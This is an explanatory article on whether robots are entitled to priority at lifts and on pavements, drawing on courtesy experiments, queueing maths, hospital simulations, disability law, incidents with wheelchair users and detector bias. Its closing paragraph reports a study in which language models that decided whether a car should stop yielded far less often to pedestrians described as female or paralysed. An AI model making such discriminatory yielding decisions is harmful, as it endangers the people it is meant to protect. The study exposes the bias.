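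Babel and colleagues found no significant evidence that a polite request softened people's reaction to a robot that went first when they expected it to wait, although they had predicted it would. The people who minded most had chosen to take the lift themselves and then watched the robot go in anyway. Their reactance (anger and resistance at a threat to one's freedom to choose) averaged 5.60 after the polite request, compared with 2.43 among people who had agreed to let the robot go first.

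If an operator wants its robots to request priority, the robots should stay put when people refuse, because otherwise the request isn't genuine. Given the finding about expectations, an operator that advertises its robots as always giving way will probably annoy people more when a robot goes first than an operator that never made that promise.

### Would people do the same for a person?

Between 50% and 83% of people agreed to give up the lift to the robot, which always gave a reason, compared with about 94% who agreed when a stranger gave a reason in Langer's photocopier experiment. The gap may not be a penalty for being a robot, because giving up a lift while carrying heavy shopping is a bigger favour than giving up a copier. Langer's participants also physically stepped aside, while people in the robot experiment clicked on an answer.

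Langer compared requests with and without a reason, whereas Babel and colleagues compared silence with a request that included a reason. Their robot might have done just as well by asking politely without mentioning the cold food.

Babel and colleagues made a more direct comparison by asking participants how they would respond to a human courier who behaved the same way. In three groups, significantly more people said they would give way to the courier than to the robot: 86% against 68%, 76% against 56%, and 72% against 50%. All three groups had expected the robot to wait. Whether the imagined courier asked made no significant difference. People may assume that a courier at a lift is in a hurry, but not that a robot is unless it tells them.

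However, they only imagined the courier, and nobody waited 30 seconds for one. Being generous to an imaginary person is easy, so the true gap between courier and robot may be smaller.

### When the robot is already ahead

In Babel's videos the person had called the lift before the robot appeared, so a robot that went first was jumping the queue, as it was in Kim's experiment. A survey by some of the same researchers, *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024), included a robot that was already ahead. Its 86 participants read 11 illustrated scenarios and rated how likely they would be to give the machine priority. When a service robot was standing ahead of them in a queue for food, the average answer was 83%. When a robot asked for priority at a lift, the averages ranged from about 30% to 45%.

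Order of arrival may explain much of this gap. One man of 28 wrote that the robot in the food queue was collecting a meal for someone and "got there first", so he could hardly justify cutting in front of it. But the scenarios also differed in other ways. Participants were asked about *accepting* the robot's priority in the food queue, but about *granting* it for the lifts. Leaving a robot where it is also takes less generosity than giving up a lift.

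Some respondents did not think it mattered who had arrived first. "The robot can wait. I am a human," wrote a man of 61 about a delivery robot at a lift. Others cared whom the robot was acting for. Two of the lift scenarios involved a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person see and talk to people. Respondents were 14 percentage points more likely to give it priority when someone was connected to it. A delivery robot also acts for a person, but a customer waiting upstairs for a parcel is much easier to forget than someone on a screen. Whether the robot should inherit that customer's claim to the lift is a moral question that cannot be settled by a survey.

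The survey and the lift experiments together make it plausible that many people would let a robot keep a place it already had. Researchers could test this quite easily by repeating Kim's experiment with the missing condition, in which the robot arrives and boards first while the person waits for the next lift.

### Should a robot behave like a person at the lift?

A robot could copy what a considerate person does at a lift, choosing where to stand and when to move according to who else is there. It could instead follow a fixed routine, such as always waiting in the same spot. Researchers at Naver Labs Europe, part of a Korean internet company, call the first approach human-like and the second machine-like.

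According to NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, delivery robots in Naver's 1784 building in Korea have their own lifts, called Roboports. This removes the conflict with passengers, but most buildings have no lifts to set aside for robots, so the laboratory has been studying how robots could share ordinary ones.

Machine-like behaviour is less rude than it sounds. Gallo, Shreepriya and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations about social norms compliance in a shared elevator scenario*, warn that a fully human-like robot may seem more socially competent than it is. If a robot backs away from the doors as a colleague would, people may assume that it also understands "go ahead, I'm waiting for someone", and expect it to move when it won't. A robot that always does the same thing is less likely to mislead people, and its engineers don't have to model human behaviour in as much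 detail.

Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) watched how people use lifts, then acted out the robot's part themselves, using a design method called bodystorming. They tested the resulting ideas in an online study. Participants held robots and people to different standards on how close to stand and who should go first, and they preferred machine-like behaviour from the robot.

The preference was less clear when people met a robot in person. Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023) had participants share a lift with a robot controlled by a hidden operator. According to NAVER LABS Europe's summary, participants valued fixed waiting positions because these made the robot easy to see and predict, but they also wanted it to adapt when the situation changed. People may notice sooner at a real lift than on a screen that a fixed position doesn't work when somebody is standing there. Participants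 also wanted clear and timely notice of what the robot was about to do, especially when it was going to go first.

The laboratory later tested a real robot that chose its own waiting position. People could often tell from its position and movement whether it would yield or go first. When it claimed priority, its position was not always enough, and people expected a clearer signal to justify the claim. People also took a turn on the spot or an automatic safety pause as deliberate, and some responded by taking back the lift, so a robot with priority may lose its turn if it hesitates. Similarly, in the stand-off in the airport hall, people mistook a robot's stop for a chance to go.

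Office workers who see robots every day seem to care about a robot's competence as well as its courtesy. In *Which Robot Do You Prefer When Boarding an Elevator*, Kim, Bak and Kim (2024) showed videos to 374 employees who share their workplace with robots. When the robot boarded and where it stood both affected how satisfied people were with the lift, but how competent the robot seemed had the most influence. This makes sense if people mainly want to get to their floor, because a robot that lets everyone in first and then takes twenty seconds to line itself up with the doors still delays them.

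### From a staged encounter to a working building

Online experiments can reach hundreds of people and show all of them exactly the same robot. Babel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated a robot's acceptability and politeness similarly online and in the laboratory. They are less sure that people would be as willing to give way in person as they are online, because a robot's size, weight and speed might matter more when it is rolling towards the same doors. Kim's participants stood next to a real robot, but they had instructions to wait while it moved, so they weren't free to step in front of it.

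Behaviour on pavements suggests that people give way to robots far more often than they say they would at a lift. In Zhou's field study in Amsterdam, pedestrians gave way in 97% of conflicts with a robot that would not yield. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) uses the term "robot privilege" for a similar pattern, in which delivery robots mostly kept to their course while people stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction. One robot honked repeatedly at a person who was handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, but silently went round a barking dog.

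The lift surveys could still be right. Stepping aside on a pavement delays someone by only a second or two, much less than waiting for a lift to make another trip. A pedestrian facing a robot that keeps coming also has little time to think about who deserves to go first. But the pavement results are a reason to be careful with the figure of a little over a third, since most people would probably give way if a robot simply drove into the lift.

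With daily use, people might get used to the robot, or a small annoyance might grow. Someone who gave up 30 seconds to a robot four times a day, over 200 working days, would lose nearly seven hours a year. The existing experiments provide little evidence on this. *It Will Not Take Long!*, an online study of repeated conflicts with a household robot, had 103 people go through six trials in two sessions, far fewer encounters than an office worker might have in a year. The survey of 374 office workers at Naver is more useful here because they already worked around robots, although they too were judging videos.

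Most of these experiments also involve only one bystander. With six people waiting, one might wave the robot in and give away a place that somebody further back was counting on. In the New York queues, people were much less likely to object to an intruder when those nearest the intruder said nothing. A robot that asks the person beside it for permission might therefore get a yes from that person and silence from the other five, and the silence would be hard to interpret.

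How often these conflicts arise depends a good deal on the building. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) reports 2,400 simulations of a hospital in which robots and human porters share one, two or four lifts. Depending on the number and speed of the lifts, the average wait ranged from 0.24 to 3.84 minutes with porters alone, and from 0.33 to 6.55 minutes when robots competed for the same lifts. Some deliveries were never completed, but only in buildings with a single, slow lift, and in the slowest case this happened even without robots. The model leaves out ordinary passengers, so real waits could be longer.

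*Feasibility of autonomous medication delivery robots considering elevator utilization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recommends sending robots with medicine only when lift congestion is below a critical level. This would avoid many of the conflicts in these experiments. It would help less with food deliveries, because people order lunch at about the time others in the building are queuing for the lift to go out for theirs.

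## Is a robot entitled to its turn?

An operator can learn from surveys what bystanders will put up with, but not whether they owe a robot anything. People who have considered that question give roughly four answers: a robot should always give way, it should keep its place because a person is waiting for what it carries, it may go first when its errand is urgent, or it should stay out of the crowd altogether. Someone can hold any of these views without believing that robots have rights. In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel and colleagues argue for treating some robots as equals in a queue, but they say they mean non-sentient machines and take no position on robot rights.

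### Always giving way

If a robot and an office worker need the same lift, only the worker can get bored or miss a meeting while waiting. A 31-year-old man in the survey by Babel and colleagues thought his own trip was probably more pressing than a delivery, and added that "the machine will not be upset about waiting". Babel and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2009 that people build robots as tools and should see them that way. On that view, a robot is no more entitled to a turn in the lift than a trolley is.

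Bystanders also never agreed to the arrangement, and the robot usually works for a company. After people in one city freed delivery robots from the snow, commenters on social media complained that the helpers were giving the companies free labour. Someone who gives up a lift to a delivery robot could make the same complaint. A rule that the robot lets everybody else in first is also easy for anyone in the lobby to check, unlike a rule that depends on who ordered its cargo or how badly they need it.

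The cost of the rule depends on how busy the lift is. Suppose that a robot boards only if nobody else is waiting when the lift arrives. Let *m* be the average number of people waiting, and suppose the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of people who turn up independently of one another. The chance that nobody is waiting is then e^(−m). If every arrival of the lift is a fresh draw, the robot needs on average

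1 / e^(−m) = e^m

arrivals before it can board. If the robot may share the lift, and there is room for it and up to *k* people, its chance of boarding at each arrival rises to

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!)

and the average number of arrivals is again one divided by that chance.

| Average number waiting (*m*) | Robot boards only if nobody is waiting | Robot can share with up to two people | Robot can share with up to four people |
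|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 arrivals | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The robot is hardly delayed when an average of half a person is waiting. With an average of three people and a lift every two minutes, it waits about 40 minutes on average, and in 36% of cases it is still waiting after the twentieth lift.

These figures assume that *m* stays constant, that successive arrivals are independent and, in the shared case, that the lift always has the same amount of free space, none of which is true of real lifts. *When Will an Elevator Arrive?* (2020), a theoretical study, shows that two lifts serving the same lobby tend to synchronise, and that a lift with limited capacity can take several trips to clear a crowd. One busy arrival therefore makes another more likely, so a robot that turns up in a rush will probably do worse than the formula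 predicts. But a robot facing a 40-minute wait might get in after 20 minutes because the lunch rush has ended.

Sharing the lift removes most of the problem, and some robots can already check for space. Building Design+Construction describes a thyssenkrupp lift interface with which a robot uses machine vision to check whether it has room to enter once the lift arrives. But some robots are unpleasant to ride with. Boing Boing (2009) published a reader's account of a robot at Stanford Hospital, about the size of a washing machine, that delivered X-ray films. As the lift doors closed, it spun round to face the exit and nearly knocked the reader down. The warning sign that prompted the account read "Do Not Board the Elevator with the Robot". Where such a sign is necessary, the robot still has to wait until the lobby is empty.

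People may also learn to take advantage of a machine that always yields. If they step in front of it every time, it gets nowhere, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a vehicle that sometimes holds its course instead. In the paper's model, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point square by square, and each chooses at every turn to go slow or fast. Slowing down loses time, but if neither slows down, both receive a larger penalty. Each does best by becoming more likely to slow down as they get closer, while always keeping some chance of carrying on.

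Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the real vehicle 20 times. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The pedestrians behaved as if meeting the vehicle were only about as bad as losing three seconds. People would surely give up more time than that to avoid being run over, but the vehicle moved at just 0.2 metres per second and had someone on board ready to stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that people may also have been avoiding an uncomfortable closeness.

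The experiment shows that a vehicle that doesn't always yield can get its share of crossings. No group met a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment doesn't show that constant yielding fails. The method would also be hard to defend at a lift, because the robot would get its turn by making people uneasy, whether or not it deserved the turn.

### When a person is waiting for the delivery

If a customer went to fetch their lunch in person, nobody would question their place at the lift. Babel and colleagues argue that a robot waiting on someone's behalf temporarily takes on that person's standing, so cutting in front of the robot amounts to cutting in front of the person. Their most persuasive example is a robot that shops for a disabled person. When bystanders cannot tell whom a robot represents, Babel and colleagues suggest giving it the benefit of the doubt, so that nobody loses out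 merely because they are absent.

Babel and colleagues found that people give a machine less priority when those it serves are out of sight, and call this a bias in how people judge whom a machine represents. Their survey respondents gave more priority to a telepresence robot when someone was connected to it. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to give up a parking space to a self-driving car full of people than to an empty one, even though the empty car might have been on its way to collect just as many people.

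This may be a bias, but respondents could also have had a good reason. The passengers in the full car are stuck until it parks, while the owner of the empty one can get on with something else. One man of 26 said he would feel "a little cheated" by a telepresence robot even with someone connected, because that person wasn't physically waiting there. Respondents also saw both machines without people before seeing them with people, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for.

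A customer waiting for a delivery at a desk is only delayed, whereas a person waiting in the lobby is also stuck there. People who let a human courier keep a place in the queue are respecting the courier's time as well as the customer's. When a robot makes the delivery, only the customer has a claim to that place, and it seems weaker, minute for minute, than the claim of someone standing at the doors.

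It is also unclear what counts as a turn at a lift. Colombino, Gallo and colleagues, in *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, analysed about 16 hours of video from a lift lobby at one of Naver's research laboratories. People followed first come, first served, but only weakly. They drifted towards the middle of the lobby and moved to a door when its lights suggested that its lift would come next. If the lights changed, they went back across the lobby and sometimes lost their place. A robot that insisted on boarding in exact order of arrival would hold people to a stricter rule than they apply to one another. It could reasonably expect people to follow that order more closely at a shop counter with a proper line.

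The law gives only limited guidance on whether a robot is entitled to its turn. According to Smart City Korea's *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robots* (2023), certified outdoor robots in South Korea have the status of pedestrians, within limits of 500 kilograms and 15 kilometres per hour. This status supports their right to be on the pavement, but pedestrians have no general right to go ahead of one another, so it supports an equal turn at most.

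### Could a customer buy ten places?

If every robot gets a place in the queue, someone who sends ten robots gets ten places. Babel and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, and the problem could already arise in practice. NAVER LABS's *Multi-Robot, Multi-Service, Multi-Floor* (2024) advertises robots "standing in line at Starbucks for you" at the company's headquarters, 1784, which has more than a hundred robots.

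Babel and colleagues reply that laws could prevent the unjustified overuse of such stand-ins and help give everyone access to them, but they don't explain how. A simpler reply is that the place belongs to the customer, so ten robots sent by one person share one place. This follows from their own argument, because a robot whose claim to a place comes from a person can't have a greater claim than that person. By the same logic, a robot carrying ten people's lunches gets one place, as a human courier would.

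Somebody would have to enforce this. In Naver's building, staff order all the robot services through a single app, so the company could count how many robots each person has sent. On a street where several delivery firms compete, nobody has that information, and the people in the queue can't get it by looking at the robots.

The rule also fails when a hundred customers send one robot each. Having to stand in a queue keeps it short, because people who don't want the coffee much won't bother. Sending a robot takes almost no effort, so more customers will join, and those who came in person will wait behind a line of robots. A café can avoid this by taking orders through an app and letting robots collect them from a separate hatch. A lift has no equivalent, but the building could limit robots to one per trip at busy times.

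Babel and colleagues expect people to object less to waiting behind a disabled owner's robot than behind one of many robots sent by a rich owner. That seems right, but bystanders can't tell the two apart unless the robot signals that its owner is disabled, which many owners would understandably refuse.

### Urgent errands

The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) says it is inadequate for robots always to give priority to people. Its main example is a robot taking emergency medical supplies to a cardiac patient. The patient may die if the robot waits for the lift, and letting it go first would delay other people by only a minute or two. Most of them would stand aside for a porter running with the same supplies, and it is hard to see why the patient should suffer because a robot is making the delivery.

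The public seems to accept part of this argument. *Investigating Perceived Task Urgency as Justification for Dominant Robot Behaviour* (Boos, Sax and Reinhardt, 2020) reports a study in which 129 people compared ten tasks that a robot might perform. A task's urgency affected whether participants thought the robot or a human should go first, but when both had equally urgent tasks, participants favoured the human more often. In tests by NAVER LABS Europe, people found a robot faster but more aggressive when it edged forward to claim a lift, and thought this behaviour was justified only in urgent cases.

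But any operator can call its errands urgent. In the lift experiment by Babel and colleagues, most people who expected an assertive robot let it go first when it asked politely, although it was only delivering food before the food got cold. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, uses hot food as its example of an errand that is urgent but not important. If people accept that excuse, delivery firms have a strong incentive to programme their robots to use it on every trip.

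The World Economic Forum article asks what would stop a logistics company from exaggerating its robots' priority and how an authority could verify that a robot really carries medical supplies, but it answers neither question. It suggests special colours, symbols or soft sounds for priority robots, which would help people notice a claim to priority but wouldn't ensure that the claim was true. It also recommends trials in airports and hospitals.

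Some hospitals already decide who has priority on their lifts. In its *Reminder* to employees, Yale New Haven Hospital gives patients priority on the lifts used to transport them and asks staff to step out when a patient needs room. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* describes signs reading "Robot Has Priority" on the service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut. In both cases the hospital sets the rule, and people waiting can know it in advance. A hospital may give its own robots priority, but it is also responsible for any delay they cause to patients.

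Babel and colleagues suggest that medical delivery robots might have the same rights as emergency vehicles. Flashing blue lights work because the law restricts who may use them and punishes misuse. A similar rule for robots could let only the pharmacy or laboratory loading the robot, not the delivery firm, certify an errand as urgent. Building managers could keep a record of urgent trips and check the contents of some deliveries. They could also limit each operator to a few urgent trips a day, giving operators a reason to save them for errands that need them.

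Certifying need would also help with the risk, raised in the World Economic Forum article, of a two-tier system in which wealthy people pay to bypass the crowd. A premium customer's sandwich would get no priority. Priority should also depend on the cargo, so that a porter carrying the same medicine gets it too.

Going first at the lift may save less time than people expect, and it would do little for a robot that still has to wait for someone to load it. In one set of simulations in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, adding two robots to a hospital's team of porters raised the share of urgent requests that were late or incomplete from 3.8% to 4.6%. The robots made extra work for the porters, who had to load, unload and help clean them. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) also used simulation, and found a similar problem with a dispatch rule that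 ignored the time robots spend waiting for staff. The rule sent robots out mostly when porters were busy, so the robots had to wait for them. Under two arrangements for staff support, 92% and 96% of the robots' trips were late.

Lift traffic still has a large effect on deliveries. In the first simulation, adding just six passenger requests an hour raised the share of all requests that were late or incomplete from 6.5% to 14.8% with porters alone, and from about 7% to 15.7% with two robots. The passenger numbers were assumptions, but the result suggests that a crowded lift delays urgent deliveries about equally whether porters or robots carry them.

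### Separate lifts and quiet hours

If robots have their own lift, nobody has to decide whether they or people go first. NAVER LABS gives peak-hour crowds as a reason for building Roboport, the robot-only lift in the 1784 building, which runs from the eighth basement level to the 28th floor. Ten carriers circulate on vertical rails 128 metres long, moving sideways at the top and bottom. Robots can therefore deliver lunch at the time when giving way to people in an ordinary lift would delay them most.

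Naver's account gives no price, but the equipment clearly took a lot of work. Choi, in *Hyundai Movex Commercializes '10 Elevator Circulation Robot Transport' at Naver New Headquarters*, reports that the logistics company Hyundai Movex began developing it with Naver in April 2020, two years before the building was completed. The shaft also takes up space on every floor it passes through, and that space could have been used for offices or another passenger lift. People may therefore still wait longer because of the robots, even though they won't see a robot go ahead of them in the lobby.

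A building with over a hundred robots can spread the cost of a dedicated lift over many deliveries, but most buildings have far fewer robots. *Naver's '1784' Smart Building Technology Lands in Tokyo, Japan* (Han, 2026) describes the company's first overseas sale of the system, to a 45-storey complex connected to Tokyo Station. Four robots will carry food from restaurants on two floors to a shared office on the seventh. The building has no robot-only lift, and Naver presents this as a selling point because it shows that the technology works in ordinary buildings. Naver, which built the dedicated lift, evidently doesn't expect most customers to want one.

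Giving way delays a robot much less during quiet hours. The Shenzhen metro robots travel outside the rush hour, and in the worked example a robot that always gives way needs only 1.6 lifts on average when the average number of people waiting is 0.5. For stock, linen or floor cleaning, running at quiet times and giving way to everybody is probably the best policy, because no customer is waiting for the robot to finish. It doesn't work for delivering lunch, or medicine that a patient needs now.

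### Whose wait counts?

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as waiting. Suppose a lift comes every two minutes and can take either the robot or three office workers. If the robot goes first, the workers lose six minutes between them. Its delivery arrives two minutes sooner, which saves two minutes for one customer if it is carrying one lunch, or 20 minutes in total if it is carrying lunches for ten customers.

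If only time spent standing at the doors counts, the workers go first in both cases. If every minute of delay counts equally, the robot goes first when it has ten lunches, but not when it has one. Urgency changes the sum because a minute matters far more to a cardiac patient than to someone expecting a sandwich. But people in queues don't normally do such sums. A person at the front doesn't go to the back just because three people behind would benefit, and supporters of the robot's turn can make the same argument for the customer who ordered first.

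For an ordinary delivery, a compromise seems reasonable. The robot could share the lift whenever there is room. Otherwise, it could let a fixed number of lifts go, perhaps three, and then keep its place ahead of people who arrived after it. It would never overtake anyone who was there first. Unlike always yielding, this limits the customer's delay, and it still mostly favours the people in the lobby. At a small lift, though, someone will eventually have to wait so that the robot can go first.

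Whether it is fair to make people wait for a robot depends partly on who benefits. In an office where most people use the delivery service, workers who wait for a robot one day may get a delivery from it the next, so the delays roughly even out. Passengers on a crowded metro platform get very little from a robot restocking a shop, so they have a better case for going first every time. Robots can also make extra work for shop staff. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* reports a café owner in Seoul saying that human riders collect their orders from inside the shop, whereas the owner has to carry a robot's order out to the street and load it.

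## How should a robot treat people who need priority?

Disabled people and others with reduced mobility already have a legal right to help when they travel. In the EU, Regulation 1107/2006 requires airport operators to give them free help from a designated arrival point, through check-in and security, to their seats on the plane. This includes people whose mobility is limited by age or a temporary injury. Passengers should ask for help 48 hours ahead, but the airport must make all reasonable efforts to help those who don't. Regulation 2021/782 gives the same groups a similar right to free help getting on and off trains at staffed stations, normally with 24 hours' notice.

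In the United States, rules under the Air Carrier Access Act place these duties mainly on airlines, which must help disabled passengers through the terminal and let them board early if they tell gate staff that they need extra time or assistance. Passengers identify themselves, so nobody has to judge their needs from how they look. Rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) require railway operators to keep lifts, ramps and other accessible features in working order.

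None of these laws mentions robots or gives a passenger right of way over one. They affect robots through the duties they place on the organisation responsible for the passenger. If an airport's cleaning robot blocks someone in a wheelchair, the airport still has to get that person to the gate, just as it would if a member of staff had left a trolley in the way. The ADA's rules come closest to covering the robot itself. The US Department of Justice says a route is not accessible if furniture or potted plants obstruct it, and a robot parked on a ramp has much the same effect. It is less clear how long the robot would have to stand there before its operator broke the law.

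### Robots in the way

Wheelchair users depend on kerb ramps, the short slopes between road and pavement, and delivery robots use them too. On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing a busy street in Pittsburgh while a Starship delivery robot stood motionless on the ramp at the far side. In an account on the website of NCDJ, a US centre for disability journalism, Ackerman describes being stuck in the road as the traffic light turned green. Ackerman then climbed the kerb beside the ramp, according to a quotation in Girma (2020). Climbing a kerb causes "a painful jolt" and can leave a wheelchair stuck halfway up.

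The University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots less than two hours after Ackerman posted about the incident, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship apologised and blamed a mapping error at that junction, saying its robots should wait behind the ramp. But Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user, had been unable to pass a robot in the middle of a pavement the same day. The Spoon mentions a similar complaint by a third wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, earlier that month. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots returned that Friday, and Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* adds that Starship had adjusted its software. A better map could stop robots from blocking the ramp, but it would not have helped Tomko. Ackerman doubted that a crossing has any good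 place for a robot to wait.

A case from 2025 is more worrying because the robot was designed to give way. On 12 September, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics robot kept moving into his path and then braked, and his scooter ran into it. The company said that a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way" (Disability Scoop, *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, 2025). The robot then sensed someone close by and made a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. In remarks quoted by Fox Business, Chaney told the news agency Storyful that the robot also backed into him.

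A scooter turns less easily than a person on foot, and Chaney was accelerating to get round the robot when it stopped. Stopping was supposed to be the safe choice, as it was in the airport hall where a robot halted in front of a mother and child. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views within two weeks. He also received death threats, remarks about his disability and accusations that he had staged the collision. Serve expressed regret and promised improvements, and Chaney asked the company to set up an accessibility council.

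More recently, several robots from the company Coco blocked a Chicago pavement at once. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco said an error had made them all change route as they left their station. A runner filmed them, and the report does not mention any disabled person, but someone in a wheelchair would have had more trouble getting round them than the runner did.

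These cases became public because somebody posted about them, so they can't be used to estimate how often robots obstruct disabled people. Starship blamed a map, Serve blamed a prediction, and Coco blamed the way its robots set out, so a fix for one of these problems would not fix the others.

### What disabled people expect from robots

For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities by video call and showed them pictures and videos of pavement robots. All 15 worried about competing with robots for space. Ten described being trapped or having to leave the pavement, and one pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots together. Two of them hesitated despite the gaps between the robots, because they could not tell whether the gaps were wide enough or what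 the robots would do next.

Three interviewees pointed out that a robot stopping to let someone pass may stop where a wheelchair needs to go. Steering a manual wheelchair around an obstacle takes effort and precise handling, so to give way to a wheelchair user, a robot needs to leave a clear route.

Four in five interviewees were interested in using delivery robots, so a rule that slows deliveries would also disadvantage disabled customers. The interviewees' average age was 32 and the oldest was 52, so the sample leaves out the older people who make up much of the public with walking difficulties. Most interviewees were imagining encounters with robots rather than recalling them, but the incidents in Pittsburgh and West Hollywood make their fears seem reasonable.

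Han and colleagues also interviewed eight people who develop or study robots. One, a product manager at a start-up, said that many young companies skip accessibility work because they would run out of money before building their first robot. Another said that firms rank features by how many people they affect, so disabled people's needs rank lower. That may be why the operators in these incidents made their changes after someone was stuck or hit.

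### Can a robot tell who needs priority?

A robot at a lift could try to pick out priority passengers and give way to them in particular. Its software would have to find each person in the camera image, notice a wheelchair, cane or other sign of need, work out what the sign means, and keep track of that person until the lift arrives. Mistakes accumulate along the way. If each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, the whole process would work about two times in three:

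0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Detectors are more likely to miss people from some groups altogether. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images taken for research on self-driving cars. The table gives the miss rate, the share of people a detector should have found but didn't, averaged across the eight detectors.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
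|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| People with lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| People with darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults. Even Faster R-CNN, among the most accurate, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found higher miss rates for children in all 24 of the best detectors it compared. Children take up less of the image, and detectors have trouble with small figures. A child standing a metre from a robot would look much bigger than one across a street, so the gap could well be smaller indoors. But Li and colleagues counted only people who were fully or almost fully visible to the camera, and in a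 boarding crowd adults often hide children.

Skin tone made no significant difference on average, though three of the eight detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly but significantly more often. *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) cites an earlier study that found more errors for people with darker skin. The results evidently depend on the detector and the images, so an operator cannot assume that its robot treats people equally. The eight detectors date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may miss fewer people.

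The best recent figures for detecting mobility aids come from *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026). The researchers filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, trained seven detectors on part of the video and tested them on the rest. The table shows the three best detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding and labelling people correctly and penalises false alarms.

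| Person in the image | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing someone in a wheelchair (both together) | 74.4 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Alone in a wheelchair | 72.2 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| Walking with a walker | 34.4 | 52.2 | 23.8 |
| No mobility aid | 44.1 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Using a cane | 8.8 | 8.7 | 14.0 |

Wheelchairs are large and distinctive, but canes are thin, and the detectors often missed them and labelled their users as ordinary pedestrians. The robot would still avoid hitting these people, but it would not give them more time. Detection would probably be harder in real conditions. The volunteers were graduate students rather than people who need these aids, and they shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The camera also looked down from a pole four metres high. A robot's camera sits much lower, where other people's legs and luggage would often hide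 a cane.

Software that recognises a wheelchair may still misread the person in it. Robots can use body posture to judge which way someone is facing, but *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) shows a widely used posture-detection system placing a wheelchair user's shin on the wheel and failing to detect a wheelchair dancer at all. The paper traces such errors to a lack of wheelchair users in the training images. Adding computer-generated images of wheelchair users improved the results.

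Keeping track of people is also difficult. In one of the Montreal test videos, the best combination of detector and tracking software split 35 people and groups into 451 tracks. A robot with that problem might let a wheelchair user go ahead, lose track of them behind a pillar, and treat them as a new arrival when they reappear.

### Why guessing is a bad idea

Many conditions that call for priority, such as heart disease, chronic pain, early pregnancy and deafness, don't show on camera. Visible signs can also mislead, since someone pushing an empty wheelchair may be a porter or its owner on a good day. Chaney uses crutches for short distances and a scooter for longer ones, so his appearance changes more than his needs do.

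Wrong guesses can offend people, such as a woman mistakenly assumed to be pregnant. In Europe, a system that labels people as disabled or pregnant may also be unlawful. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about a person's health except on certain grounds, such as explicit consent, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this special protection also covers information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. People waiting at a lift have not given that consent. Less revealing sensors would help somewhat. The hospital robot that Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues described in *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (2017) recognised wheelchairs, crutches and walkers from distance measurements, without needing ordinary photographs, but it still sorted people by disability.

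A robot can sometimes treat people differently without being unfair. Hurtado and colleagues think it is acceptable for a robot to move at a different speed around older adults than around young people, because the physical difference is a good reason, but that it is unacceptable to vary its speed by race. They also analyse a navigation system whose rules took gender into account, so that the robot would never come close to a woman for an interaction. The designers wanted to respect personal space, but the robot therefore served women from further away.

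Some developers now hand such judgements to general-purpose AI models, which can do the opposite of what a courteous person would. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on descriptions of real traffic images in which a pedestrian was about to cross. An AI model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 3,157. They then added details about the pedestrian, changed nothing else, and asked the language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text left out their gender, but for only 61% when it described them as female. It stopped for 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed.

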